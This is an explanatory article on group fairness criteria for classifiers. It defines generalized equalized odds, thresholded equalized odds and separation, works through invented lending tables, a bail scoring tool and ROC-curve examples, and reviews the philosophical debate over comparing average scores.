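# Generalized equalized odds and thresholded equalized odds

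## Scores, thresholds and error rates by group

Generalized equalized odds and thresholded equalized odds are two group fairness criteria for classifiers, the statistical models that predict a yes-or-no fact about a person. Both compare people with the same actual outcome, such as borrowers who repaid, across groups such as races or sexes. Generalized equalized odds requires that these people receive the same average score from the model in every group. Thresholded equalized odds requires that the same proportion of them in every group score above a fixed threshold and so receive the favourable decision. A model can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

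### From a score to a decision

A classifier takes facts about a person, such as income, debts or past convictions, and returns a score R, which here runs from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a positive outcome is more likely. The score is used to predict the recorded outcome Y, which in lending is 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults. A threshold t turns the score into a decision, which is yes if R is above t and no otherwise.

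A cutoff is a crude rule, but if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, no other use of the same information has a lower expected cost. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) starts from this standard result. The best cutoff depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that lending to a defaulter costs 82 units and turning away a good borrower costs 18. The lender then gains on average by lending to someone with repayment probability p when 18p exceeds 82(1 − p), or when p exceeds 0.82. If the two costs were equal, the cutoff would be 0.5.

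The figure of 82% comes from American credit scoring. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), the source of equalized odds in its modern form, studied credit scores from 2003 on a scale from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, and at that score 82% of people avoided default on all of their accounts over the following 18 to 24 months. Default on any particular new loan was much rarer, at about 2%. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, required a minimum score of 620 in its automated underwriting system until November 2025 (Orrick, *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score*, 2025). It now applies a threshold to its own estimate of risk instead (Fannie Mae, *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*).

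Bail decisions are less mechanical. Some American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. It converts nine facts about a defendant, among them age and earlier missed court dates, into one score for failure to appear in court and another for a new arrest. Both run from 1 to 6, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that lower scores mean a better chance of success. That is the reverse of the coding used here, so it helps to read each score as a chance of success. The Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* lists a new-arrest score of 1 as a 91% chance of staying arrest-free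 and a score of 6 as a 47% chance. For a defendant with an 81% chance of appearing in court, the release conditions go from Level 1 to Level 2 as the arrest-free chance drops from 68% to 55%, so there is a threshold between those two percentages.

The same tool also contains a sharper threshold, a "violence flag" that switches from no to yes at four points in the tables of Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence (two points) with a pending charge (one) and one earlier non-violent conviction (one) gets the flag, but would not get it without the pending charge. Judges keep their discretion, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) states that a release matrix should never include detention. Anyone auditing bail decisions therefore has to settle first whether "the decision" means the flag,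 the recommended level or the judge's order.

### Groups and error rates

A small invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A lender scores 200 applicants from each of two groups, using a model that produces only three different scores.

| Score | Group 1 applicants | Group 1 repayers | Group 2 applicants | Group 2 repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
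| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 160 | 16 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 200 | 40 |

The group, A, is the protected category that defines the groups being compared. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, here 100 of 200 (0.50) for group 1 and 40 of 200 (0.20) for group 2.

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.4. The true positive rate is the share of people with outcome 1 who get the positive decision. It is 0.92 in group 1 (92 of 100 repayers) and 0.60 in group 2 (24 of 40). The false positive rate is the share of people with outcome 0 who get the positive decision. It is 0.28 in group 1 (28 of 100 defaulters) and 0.10 in group 2 (16 of 160).

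Calibration within groups is a property of the score and involves no threshold. Benger and Ligett define it by the condition P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s for every score s that occurs in group a. In the table, 72 of the 80 people in group 1 with a score of 0.9 repay, as do 9 of the 10 in group 2, so the repayment rate is 0.9 in both groups. The repayment rates for scores of 0.5 and 0.1 also match the scores in both groups. A given score therefore implies the same chance of repayment in either group, but a creditworthy applicant from group 2 is still much more likely to be refused than one from group 1.

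The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that people who work on risk often call the bad outcome "positive", which swaps false positives with false negatives. The best-known dispute in the field uses this coding. When Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) criticised the COMPAS recidivism score in *Machine Bias*, a false positive was a defendant rated high-risk who did not reoffend. In the coding used here, that person is a false negative, someone with a good outcome and a bad decision.

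### Equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions

Hardt and colleagues write the decision as Ŷ, with 1 for yes. A predictor satisfies equalized odds with respect to A and Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For two groups, labelled 0 and 1 in the formula, and a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation for y = 1 equates the true positive rates and the equation for y = 0 equates the false positive rates. Group membership may still be correlated with the decision, but only through the outcome. Equal opportunity keeps only the first equation, so people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, with no condition on people who would default. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) uses the term predictive equality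 for equal false positive rates alone.

The invented lender fails both equations, with gaps of 0.32 in true positive rates and 0.18 in false positive rates. Auditors often report a single figure, and *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, takes the larger gap, which would be 0.32 here. Its point about sample size also applies, because group 2's true positive rate is estimated from 40 repayers rather than all 200 applicants. The estimate is therefore much less reliable than the group's size suggests.

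*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives counts that satisfy equalized odds exactly. One group has 40 people with a positive outcome and 10 with a negative one, and the other group has the reverse. The classifier approves every positive case in both groups, along with 2 of the 10 negative cases in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. Both groups therefore have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.2, but the classifier approves 42 of 50 people in the first group and only 18 of 50 in the second.

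That last difference is a defect under demographic parity, an older criterion that requires equal selection rates, but not under equalized odds. A bank that preselects 30% of the mortgage applicants in each group satisfies demographic parity, regardless of which applicants it picks. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, both building on earlier work by Dwork and colleagues.

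First, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 100 people in group 1 of the table and 40 in group 2. To equalize these numbers, it would have to refuse 60 people who would repay, lend to 60 who would default, or do some of each. Equalized odds allows the perfect predictor, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

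The second complaint is that demographic parity allows a lender to select carefully in one group and at random in another. The lender could pick the 100 repayers in group 1 and 100 random people from group 2. The selection rates would match, but only about 20 of the 100 people from group 2 would repay. This violates equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, and the false positive rate is 0 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. High overall accuracy can also hide the problem. With 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, a model that is perfect on the majority and guesses at random between two outcomes for the minority is still right 95% of the time.

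Equalized odds also faces two serious objections. When base rates differ, the most accurate predictor available will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes the model perform worse for some people than it could. *Classification* replies that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing error rates by group pressures the decision maker to collect better data. That is a fair defence of measuring the rates, but a weaker defence of forcing them to be equal. The second objection is that equal error rates do no good if the recorded outcome Y itself reflects injustice. This problem seems more serious for bail than for lending, since a new arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. Hardt and colleagues present a violation of equalized odds as a reason to look closer, not as proof of unfairness, and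 they do not treat meeting the criterion as proof of fairness.

### The ROC curve

Everything so far held the threshold still. Moving it changes both error rates together, and the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) is the path they trace. The false positive rate goes on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. For group a, the point at threshold t is

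C_a(t) = ( P(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) ).

At a threshold of 0, the invented lender approves everyone, so both groups are at (1, 1). At 0.4, group 1 is at (0.28, 0.92) and group 2 is at (0.10, 0.60). At 0.7, only people with a score of 0.9 get loans, which puts group 1 at (0.08, 0.72) and group 2 at roughly (0.006, 0.225). At 0.9, nobody's score is above the threshold, so both groups are at (0, 0). The path of a better score bends closer to the top left corner, where all repayers and no defaulters get loans.

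Equalized odds for decisions requires the groups to be at the same point of this plane. No shared threshold achieves that in the example, apart from the useless ones that approve everybody or nobody. Separate thresholds for each group do not help either, because the two sets of points have only those endpoints in common. Hardt and colleagues use randomization to reach the points in between. The lender could approve a random half of the 0.9 applicants in group 1, while approving all the 0.9 applicants in group 2 and a random 36% of those at 0.5. Then 36% of repayers and 4% of defaulters get loans in both groups, so equalized odds holds, but 40 of the best applicants in group 1 are turned away at random. Other common points exist, with different balances of errors, but at any given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is the highest that the worst-served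 group can reach.

In a credit dataset of 301,536 people, Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for any of the three minority groups they examined. Under one shared cutoff, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. A lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with the shared cutoff, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These figures depend on the assumed costs and on scores that are more than twenty years old, and a lender free to retrain its model might well do better. The comparison still shows that most of the loss under equalized odds comes from the second equation, the one for people who default.

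### Scores or decisions

Benger and Ligett note that a single threshold usually cannot satisfy criteria of this kind unless the score already does, which shifts attention from the decision to the score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a reason to examine the score: if, among people with the same outcome, one group systematically gets more favourable scores than another, then decisions based on those scores treat people unequally in a way that the outcome cannot justify. Scores also remain in use longer than thresholds. Fannie Mae dropped its 620 minimum in a single update, and an audit of decisions made at 620 provides little information about a lender that has moved to 660.

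One argument for applying the criterion to decisions rather than scores is that people are affected by the decisions. If a lender's cutoff is 0.82, applicants with scores of 0.95 and 0.85 get the same answer, and the difference between their scores may never matter to either of them. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats an audit of yes-or-no decisions as direct and tests on scores as proxies. These proxies can mislead. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares average scores with decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 and warns that the two can rank the same models differently.

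## Generalized equalized odds: equal average scores among people with the same outcome

Generalized equalized odds (GEO) applies to the scores themselves, before anyone has chosen a threshold. Write E[R | A = a, Y = y] for the average score of the people in group a whose outcome is y. A score satisfies GEO when

E[R | A = a, Y = y] = E[R | A = b, Y = y] for every pair of groups a and b and for both y = 1 and y = 0.

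The invented lender from the previous section fails this test. Its repayers have an average score of (72 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.756 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2, a gap of about a third of the scale. Its defaulters average 0.244 in group 1 and 0.1425 in group 2.

### From balance to GEO

The condition first appeared under a different name. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, called the equation for y = 1 balance for the positive class and the equation for y = 0 balance for the negative class. In their model, a procedure sorts people into bins according to their recorded features, and everyone in bin b gets the score v_b. Suppose group t has μ_t people with a positive outcome, and the procedure is expected to put m_tb of them in bin b. Balance for the positive class is then

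(1/μ_1) Σ_b m_1b v_b = (1/μ_2) Σ_b m_2b v_b.

The equation for the negative class has the same form but averages over people whose outcome is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues state both equations for two groups and note that extending them to more groups is straightforward. They distinguish balance from statistical parity, which is demographic parity applied to the average score of all members of each group.

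Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, rewrote the same conditions as error rates. For a classifier h_t used on group t, they define

- the generalized false positive rate, c_fp(h_t) = E[h_t(x) | y = 0];
- the generalized false negative rate, c_fn(h_t) = E[1 − h_t(x) | y = 1].

A defaulter with a score of 0.9 thus counts as nine tenths of a false positive, and a repayer with the same score counts as one tenth of a false negative. When the generalized false positive and false negative rates both match across groups, the classifiers satisfy what Pleiss and colleagues call probabilistic equalized odds. The generalized false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with outcome 1, so equalizing it is equivalent to equalizing the generalized true positive rate. The definition also allows a separate classifier for each group. If both classifiers give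 everybody the same constant score c, the generalized false positive rate is c and the generalized false negative rate is 1 − c in each group, so the condition holds. Both a useless model and a perfect one can therefore satisfy GEO, as they can equalized odds.

The name GEO and the tolerance come from Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*. Their version covers any finite number of groups:

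−ε ≤ E[R | A = a, Y = y] − E[R | Y = y] ≤ ε, for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

Generalized equalized odds compares each group's average score with the pooled average of everyone who has the same outcome, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two groups with each other. The two versions are equivalent when ε = 0. When ε is positive they are not, because two groups can each be within ε of the pooled average, on opposite sides, and differ from each other by as much as 2ε. Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate version uses a ratio, requiring each group's average to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the other's. The three measures give rather different results for the invented lender.

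| Measure | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Larger average divided by smaller | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| Largest distance from the pooled average | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The difference between the groups' average scores is less than a third as large among defaulters as among repayers, but the ratios are nearly equal because the defaulters' averages are small. The ratio also depends on whether it compares average scores or generalized error rates. For repayers, the ratio of average scores is 1.76, while the ratio of generalized false negative rates, 0.57 and 0.244, is 2.34. The difference is the same size either way. AIF360, an open-source library of fairness metrics, uses the larger of the defaulters' and repayers' differences, which would be 0.33 here. A tolerance such as 0.05 is hard to interpret unless the auditor states which measure it applies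 to.

Constraining averages is appealing partly for computational reasons. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) point out that full equalized odds is an extremely strong condition for a real-valued score, because the groups' error rates must match at every threshold (this is called separation and is covered in the next section). They also prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that finding a good linear score whose sign alone satisfies equalized odds can take exponential time. A constraint on averages is much easier to handle because it is linear in the scores, which is why Wei and colleagues can correct scores to meet it by convex optimization.

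Woodworth and colleagues treat equal conditional averages as a relaxation of equalized odds, credit it to earlier applied work, and propose a different relaxation that they call equalized correlations:

cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A).

With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, GEO implies equalized correlations. Under GEO, the average score given outcome Y is c + dY in both groups, for some constants c and d. Therefore cov(R, A) = d · cov(Y, A) and cov(R, Y) = d · var(Y), which makes the two sides of the equalized correlations equation equal. The converse fails because equalized correlations imposes only one equation, while GEO requires two, one for each outcome. GEO is thus stronger than equalized correlations and weaker than separation.

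### Yes-or-no outputs and lotteries

Suppose three people with outcome 0 have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their generalized false positive rate is the average, 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 turns the scores into decisions of 0, 0 and 1, and the average of those is one third, which is the ordinary false positive rate. Both calculations are averages over the same three people. When the numbers are all 0 or 1, an average is simply a share:

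E[Ŷ | A = a, Y = y] = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y).

Pleiss and colleagues note that their generalized rates become the standard ones if the classifier outputs only 0 or 1. This is the sense in which GEO "reduces to" equalized odds. Scores that meet GEO can still produce decisions that violate equalized odds once a threshold is applied. Suppose three people with outcome 0 in a second group all score 0.3. The generalized false positive rate is 0.3 in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 the ordinary false positive rate is one third in the first group and zero in the second. Wei and colleagues describe the thresholded condition as a parallel notion, which they measure in their experiments but do not optimize.

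If a score takes only two values, whether 0 and 1 or any other u and v with v the higher, a group's average is u + (v − u) × (share of the group with v). Equal averages therefore mean equal shares, provided that u and v are the same in both groups. This can fail when the score has a third possible value. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of another group scores 0 and the other half 1, the averages are equal but the decisions differ at almost any threshold.

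There is a second case in which GEO and equalized odds coincide exactly. Imagine that the lender holds a lottery and approves each applicant with probability equal to the score. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = E[R | A = a, Y = y],

so the true and false positive rates of the lottery are the generalized rates of the score. Woodworth and colleagues calculate the error rates of a randomized predictor like this, by averaging each person's probability of a positive prediction. The three people with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would get 0.9 loans between them on average, a rate of 0.3. In any single draw the rate can be anything from 0 to 1, and there is a 29% chance that none of the three gets a loan. The equality also depends on the draw using nothing except the score. If a loan officer reruns unlucky draws for favoured applicants, it no longer holds.

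Few lenders would want such a lottery. In group 1 of the example, it would result in 100 loans on average, of which about 76 would be repaid. If the lender instead approved all 80 applicants with a score of 0.9 and a random 20 of those with 0.5, 82 of the 100 loans would be repaid. People also dislike decisions made by chance. Pleiss and colleagues propose a correction that replaces the scores of randomly chosen people with their group's average, and they concede that most practitioners would object to it, especially in health care or criminal justice. The lottery is best treated as a way to interpret the generalized rates, and it fits only where a score of 0.6 is worth exactly 0.6 of a positive decision.

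### The case for comparing averages

Kleinberg and colleagues defend the balance conditions by appealing to desert. They argue that if people in different groups go on to behave comparably, the procedure should treat them comparably. In their criminal justice example, where a high score means high risk, the people who never reoffend in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". To derive GEO from this argument, one must assume that people with the same outcome should get the same treatment, that the score is the treatment, and that harm or benefit rises in proportion to the score.

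Philosophers have mainly attacked the idea that people with the same outcome should be treated the same. The best-known counterexample is Brian Hedden's, which *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) summarizes before replying to it. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses that number as the person's score. This predictor is perfectly fair. The people are then divided between two rooms, so that the labels in one room are close to 0 and 1 and the labels in the other are close to 0.5, with the same average in both. The predictor now violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria that Hedden examined, satisfying only calibration.

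This is easy to check for average scores. Let half the coins in the first room have a label of 0.9 and half 0.1, and let the second room's labels be 0.6 and 0.4. People whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the first room and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 in the second. The averages differ because the first room's coins are more predictable. To satisfy GEO without changing the second room's scores, the predictor could report 0.525 for the 0.9 coins and 0.475 for the 0.1 coins, but this discards most of the information in its scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) similarly concludes, in general terms, that balance must sometimes conflict with useful prediction, although equalizing the odds is a good idea in some settings.

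Viganò and colleagues reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, while a recidivism or credit score comes from data about other people. A defendant's chance of rearrest can't be measured through repeated trials, as a coin's bias can. Predicting from other people's records arguably infringes a person's right to be treated as an individual, and fairness may then require extra conditions about the harm of misclassification that it doesn't require for coins. This seems right as a limit on what Hedden's example proves. It is a weaker argument for GEO in particular, because a concern about misclassification applies at least as naturally to the error rates of decisions as to average scores.

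Calibration, the only criterion the coin case does not rule out, has critics too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common claim that calibration within groups makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, because actual people belong to many groups at once. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that fairness may require calibration in some settings but not others, and that examples supporting equal error rates do not generalize either. The reasonable position is that a gap in average scores among people with the same outcome calls for an explanation, and that "one group is harder to predict" is sometimes an adequate one. It may not be adequate if a lender made no effort to collect good data on that group.

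How far the score is itself the treatment depends on its use, as Wei and colleagues discuss in the longer version of their paper, *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019). In health risk assessment, a patient's estimated risk of a stroke can be the final product. A hiring manager, by contrast, weighs a candidate's score against interview reports, and the developer of the score has little control over how. Wei and colleagues suggest making the scores fair anyway, perhaps alongside efforts to make the manager fairer. This is a sensible precaution, but the candidate's treatment is still the job offer, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal chances of an offer. When a lender uses a fixed cutoff, the score is plainly not the treatment.

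Proportional harm is the premise that singles out the average. Suppose the benefit of a score R to a person with outcome y is α_y + β_y R, with the same constants in every group. The average benefit in group a is then

α_y + β_y E[R | A = a, Y = y],

and, as long as β_y is not zero, it is equal across groups exactly when the average scores are. A lender that cuts the interest rate by a fixed amount for each extra hundredth of the score comes close to this. With a cutoff, the whole benefit arrives in one jump, and the bail matrices described earlier also move in steps. Smooth benefits can cause trouble as well. If the benefit is the square of the score, the people with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 get 0.137 on average and the people who all have 0.3 get 0.09, despite their equal average scores. An auditor who knows nothing about the shape of the benefit would need the whole distribution of scores to match.

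Even with proportional benefits, an average lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Kleinberg and colleagues justify balance by comparing two individuals who behave alike, but their formal condition compares groups. The person with a score of 0.1 gets a third of what each member of the other group gets, and the averages match only because someone else in the same group has 0.6. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, is a stronger notion than theirs.

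### Scores that are not probabilities

The lottery and the idea of a tenth of a false negative make sense only if the score is a probability, or could at least be used as one. The AIF360 documentation therefore specifies probability estimates as the input for its generalized rates. Many scores in use are points, such as credit scores from 300 to 850 or bail scores from 1 to 6, and for these 1 − R has no meaning.

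Whether a score satisfies GEO can depend on its scale, so if the scale is arbitrary, the result of the audit is too. Decisions at a threshold depend only on who is above it, so a developer can stretch or squeeze the scale without changing any of them, provided that people stay in the same order and the threshold moves with the scores. The averages can still change. Squaring every score, for example, preserves the order but changes the two groups' averages from 0.3 each to 0.137 and 0.09. The original score satisfies GEO and the squared score does not, although both allow exactly the same decisions.

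A straight-line conversion preserves equality between group averages. Subtracting 300 from a credit score and dividing by 550 puts it between 0 and 1, and two groups with equal averages in points will have equal averages on the new scale. Only the tolerance needs converting, with 0.02 corresponding to 11 points. Converting points into chances of repayment may not preserve equality, because an extra point may add more to the chance at some scores than at others. Groups with equal averages in points may then have unequal average chances of repayment, or the other way round.

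A score between 0 and 1 may also not be a probability in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues do not require their corrected scores to remain calibrated, so an applicant with a corrected score of 0.7 may no longer have a 70% chance of repaying. The lender could still use these scores to run the lottery, and its error rates would still be equal across groups. But a loan officer who read 0.7 as a 70% chance of repaying would be misled. A later section explains why the scores usually cannot stay calibrated when base rates differ.

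### Other uses of the name

"Generalized" here means extended from decisions to scores. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) uses the word in the same sense for demographic parity and credits Pleiss and colleagues. Elsewhere it can refer to outcomes with more than two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) defines "General Label Equalized Odds" by the condition

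P(h(X) = k | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(X) = k | Y = y) for every group a, true class y and predicted class k.

With three classes, that makes nine rates to compare for each group. All nine are rates of definite predictions, not average scores. Hardt and colleagues stated in 2016 that their definition of equalized odds covers multi-class and continuous outcomes, so the extension is also less new than its name suggests. Woodworth and colleagues' procedure for learning fair classifiers deals with yes-or-no outcomes, although they are sometimes credited with the multi-class version.

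The older names are still used. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists "balance for the positive class" separately from equal false positive rates. Pleiss and colleagues often drop the word "probabilistic" and write only "Equalized Odds", so a reader can easily mistake their results about average scores for results about decisions.

The abbreviation is ambiguous too. In *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025), GEO stands for generalized equal opportunity, a measure designed for protected attributes such as age that vary continuously. For a score g and a protected attribute S it is

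ΔGEO(g) = E_S | E[g(X) | S, Y = 1] − E[g(X) | Y = 1] |.

This measure covers only people with outcome 1, and it averages, across the values of S, the distances from the pooled mean instead of taking the largest. The invented lender would get 0.16, about half the 0.33 that AIF360 would report, and its treatment of defaulters would not affect the result.

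## Separation: equal score distributions among people with the same outcome

GEO compares one number per group and outcome, the average score. Hardt and colleagues extend equalized odds to scores in a stricter way, by requiring the score R to be independent of the group A given the outcome Y. This condition now usually goes by the name of separation. For every set S of scores, every pair of groups a and b, and both outcomes y,

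P(R ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) = P(R ∈ S | A = b, Y = y).

Among people who repay, every group must have the same share scoring 0.9, the same share scoring 0.5, and so on for every other score. The same must hold among people who default.

The invented lender's scores fail this test, but a different model for the same 400 applicants could pass it:

| Score | Group 1 repayers | Group 1 defaulters | Group 2 repayers | Group 2 defaulters |
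|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 4 | 96 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 40 | 160 |

In both groups, 60% of repayers score 0.9, 30% score 0.5 and 10% score 0.1. Among defaulters in both groups, the corresponding shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The groups' overall score distributions differ because their base rates are still 0.50 and 0.20. In group 1, 35% of people score 0.9, compared with 20% in group 2.

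### Equalized odds at every shared threshold

A score satisfies separation if and only if its decisions satisfy equalized odds at every threshold shared by all groups.

Suppose first that separation holds, and choose any threshold t. Let S be the set of scores above t. The equation above then becomes

P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) = P(R > t | A = b, Y = y).

This is equalized odds at threshold t, and the argument holds for any t the lender chooses. Hardt and colleagues add that any other decision rule that uses only the score also satisfies equalized odds. That includes lotteries and, when the decision is whether to refer someone to a loan officer, rules such as "refer everyone between 0.4 and 0.7".

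Now suppose that equalized odds holds at every shared threshold. For any s below t, the share of people who score above s but not above t is

P(s < R ≤ t | A = a, Y = y) = P(R > s | A = a, Y = y) − P(R > t | A = a, Y = y).

Both terms on the right are the same in every group, so the left side is too. Every interval of scores therefore contains the same share of each group's repayers, and the same share of each group's defaulters. The shares in all the intervals determine the whole distribution, so separation holds. In the table, the true positive rate is 0.90 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.60 at a threshold of 0.7, so 30% of repayers have scores between the two thresholds.

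How many thresholds an auditor has to check depends on how many values the score can take. Two are enough for the three-valued score in the table, and five for a bail score from 1 to 6. A credit score from 300 to 850 has 551 possible values, so it needs 550 thresholds, each with two equations for every pair of groups. An auditor who checks only decisions made with a threshold of 620 tests two of the 1,100 equations for each pair. Checking all of them takes a lot of data, since even in the small table only four repayers from group 2 have a score of 0.1.

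Separation also implies GEO. When a score takes finitely many values, its average is

E[R | A = a, Y = y] = Σ_s s · P(R = s | A = a, Y = y),

and under separation every probability in this sum is the same across groups. In the table, repayers average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70 in both groups, and defaulters average 0.30. Continuous scores work the same way, with an integral in place of the sum.

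The argument still works if a function g(R) replaces R. Under separation, the average squared score is equal across groups, and so is the average after points are converted to probabilities. Unlike GEO, separation therefore does not depend on the scale of the score or the shape of the benefit. GEO does not imply separation, because groups can have the same average score but different distributions, as in the earlier example of three defaulters at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three others at 0.3.

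### Identical and matching ROC curves

In terms of the groups' ROC curves, separation requires C_a(t) = C_b(t) for every t, and Hardt and colleagues call such curves identical. They call the curves matching under a weaker condition, that the two sets of points are the same:

{C_a(t) : t ∈ ℝ} = {C_b(t) : t ∈ ℝ}.

Matching ROC curves pass through the same points, but possibly at different thresholds. Identical curves also have the same threshold at each point. An ordinary ROC plot does not mark the thresholds, so the two cases look the same.

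Hardt and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal distributions. The outcome Y and the group A each take the values −1 and 1. A feature X is normally distributed with mean Y and variance 1, whichever group the person is in, and the score is R = X + A. Everyone in group 1 thus gets a bonus of one unit and everyone in group −1 a penalty of one unit. (These scores can be any real number.)

Among people with group a and outcome y, R is normal with mean y + a and variance 1. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

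P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) = Φ(y + a − t).

Substituting the two outcomes gives each group's curve, with the false positive rate first:

C_1(t) = ( Φ(−t), Φ(2 − t) ) and C_−1(t) = ( Φ(−2 − t), Φ(−t) ).

| Threshold | Group 1: false positive rate | Group 1: true positive rate | Group −1: false positive rate | Group −1: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
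| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.16 |

At a shared threshold of 0, someone in group 1 with a negative outcome is exactly as likely to get the positive decision as someone in group −1 with a positive outcome. With a threshold of 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1, both groups have a false positive rate of 0.16 and a true positive rate of 0.84.

The same thing happens all along the curve. Replacing t by t + 2 in the formula for C_1 gives (Φ(−2 − t), Φ(−t)), so

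C_−1(t) = C_1(t + 2) for every t.

The shift is two units because one group gains a unit and the other loses one. Hardt and colleagues write the relation as C_0(t) = C_1(t − 1), which does not match their coding of the groups as −1 and 1. The slip does not affect their point, because both curves satisfy TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 2), which does not include the threshold, so a plot would show a single curve.

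Overlapping ROC curves are therefore no evidence that a shared threshold is fair. They show that the score ranks people equally well within each group, and a bonus for a whole group doesn't change the ranking within that group. It doesn't change the area under the curve either. This common summary measure is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the same group with a negative one, and here it is 0.92 in both groups. But when the curves match, separate thresholds can equalize the error rates without a lottery.

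Real scores come close to this pattern. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) analysed a COMPAS dataset of 7,214 people, reversing the score so that higher is better. The ROC curves of black and white defendants differed by only 0.016 on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). At shared thresholds, however, black defendants' true positive rates were lower by 0.16 on average and their false positive rates by 0.15, and neither gap is likely to be chance (p < 0.01 for both).

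A logistic regression predicting who earns more than $50,000 from census data had a slightly better ROC curve for women than for men along almost its whole length. Yet women had lower true and false positive rates than men at every shared threshold. An auditor who looked only at the ROC curves might have concluded that the model, if anything, favoured women.

### Two stories behind the same data

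Separation is the strongest of the three criteria, but Hardt and colleagues prove that it shares a limitation with the other two. They call a property of a score oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the score. An oblivious test requires no information about how the model works or what its inputs mean, so it is often the only kind an outside auditor can run on a proprietary score. In the normal example, two quite different scenarios produce the same joint distribution, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

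In the profiling story, group membership A affects the outcome, and the outcome affects a feature X that is otherwise unrelated to the group. For a loan, X might be the applicant's financial activity. The lender also knows something that reveals the group but says nothing else about repayment, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession. A score that uses X alone satisfies separation, but a lender that wants the best predictions adds a bonus or penalty based on group membership, which gives the score X + A.

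In the wealth example, group membership affects wealth, W, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The best score is W. Using it does not look like direct discrimination, but it violates separation. To satisfy separation, the lender has to use W − A, which lowers the richer group's scores and raises the poorer group's.

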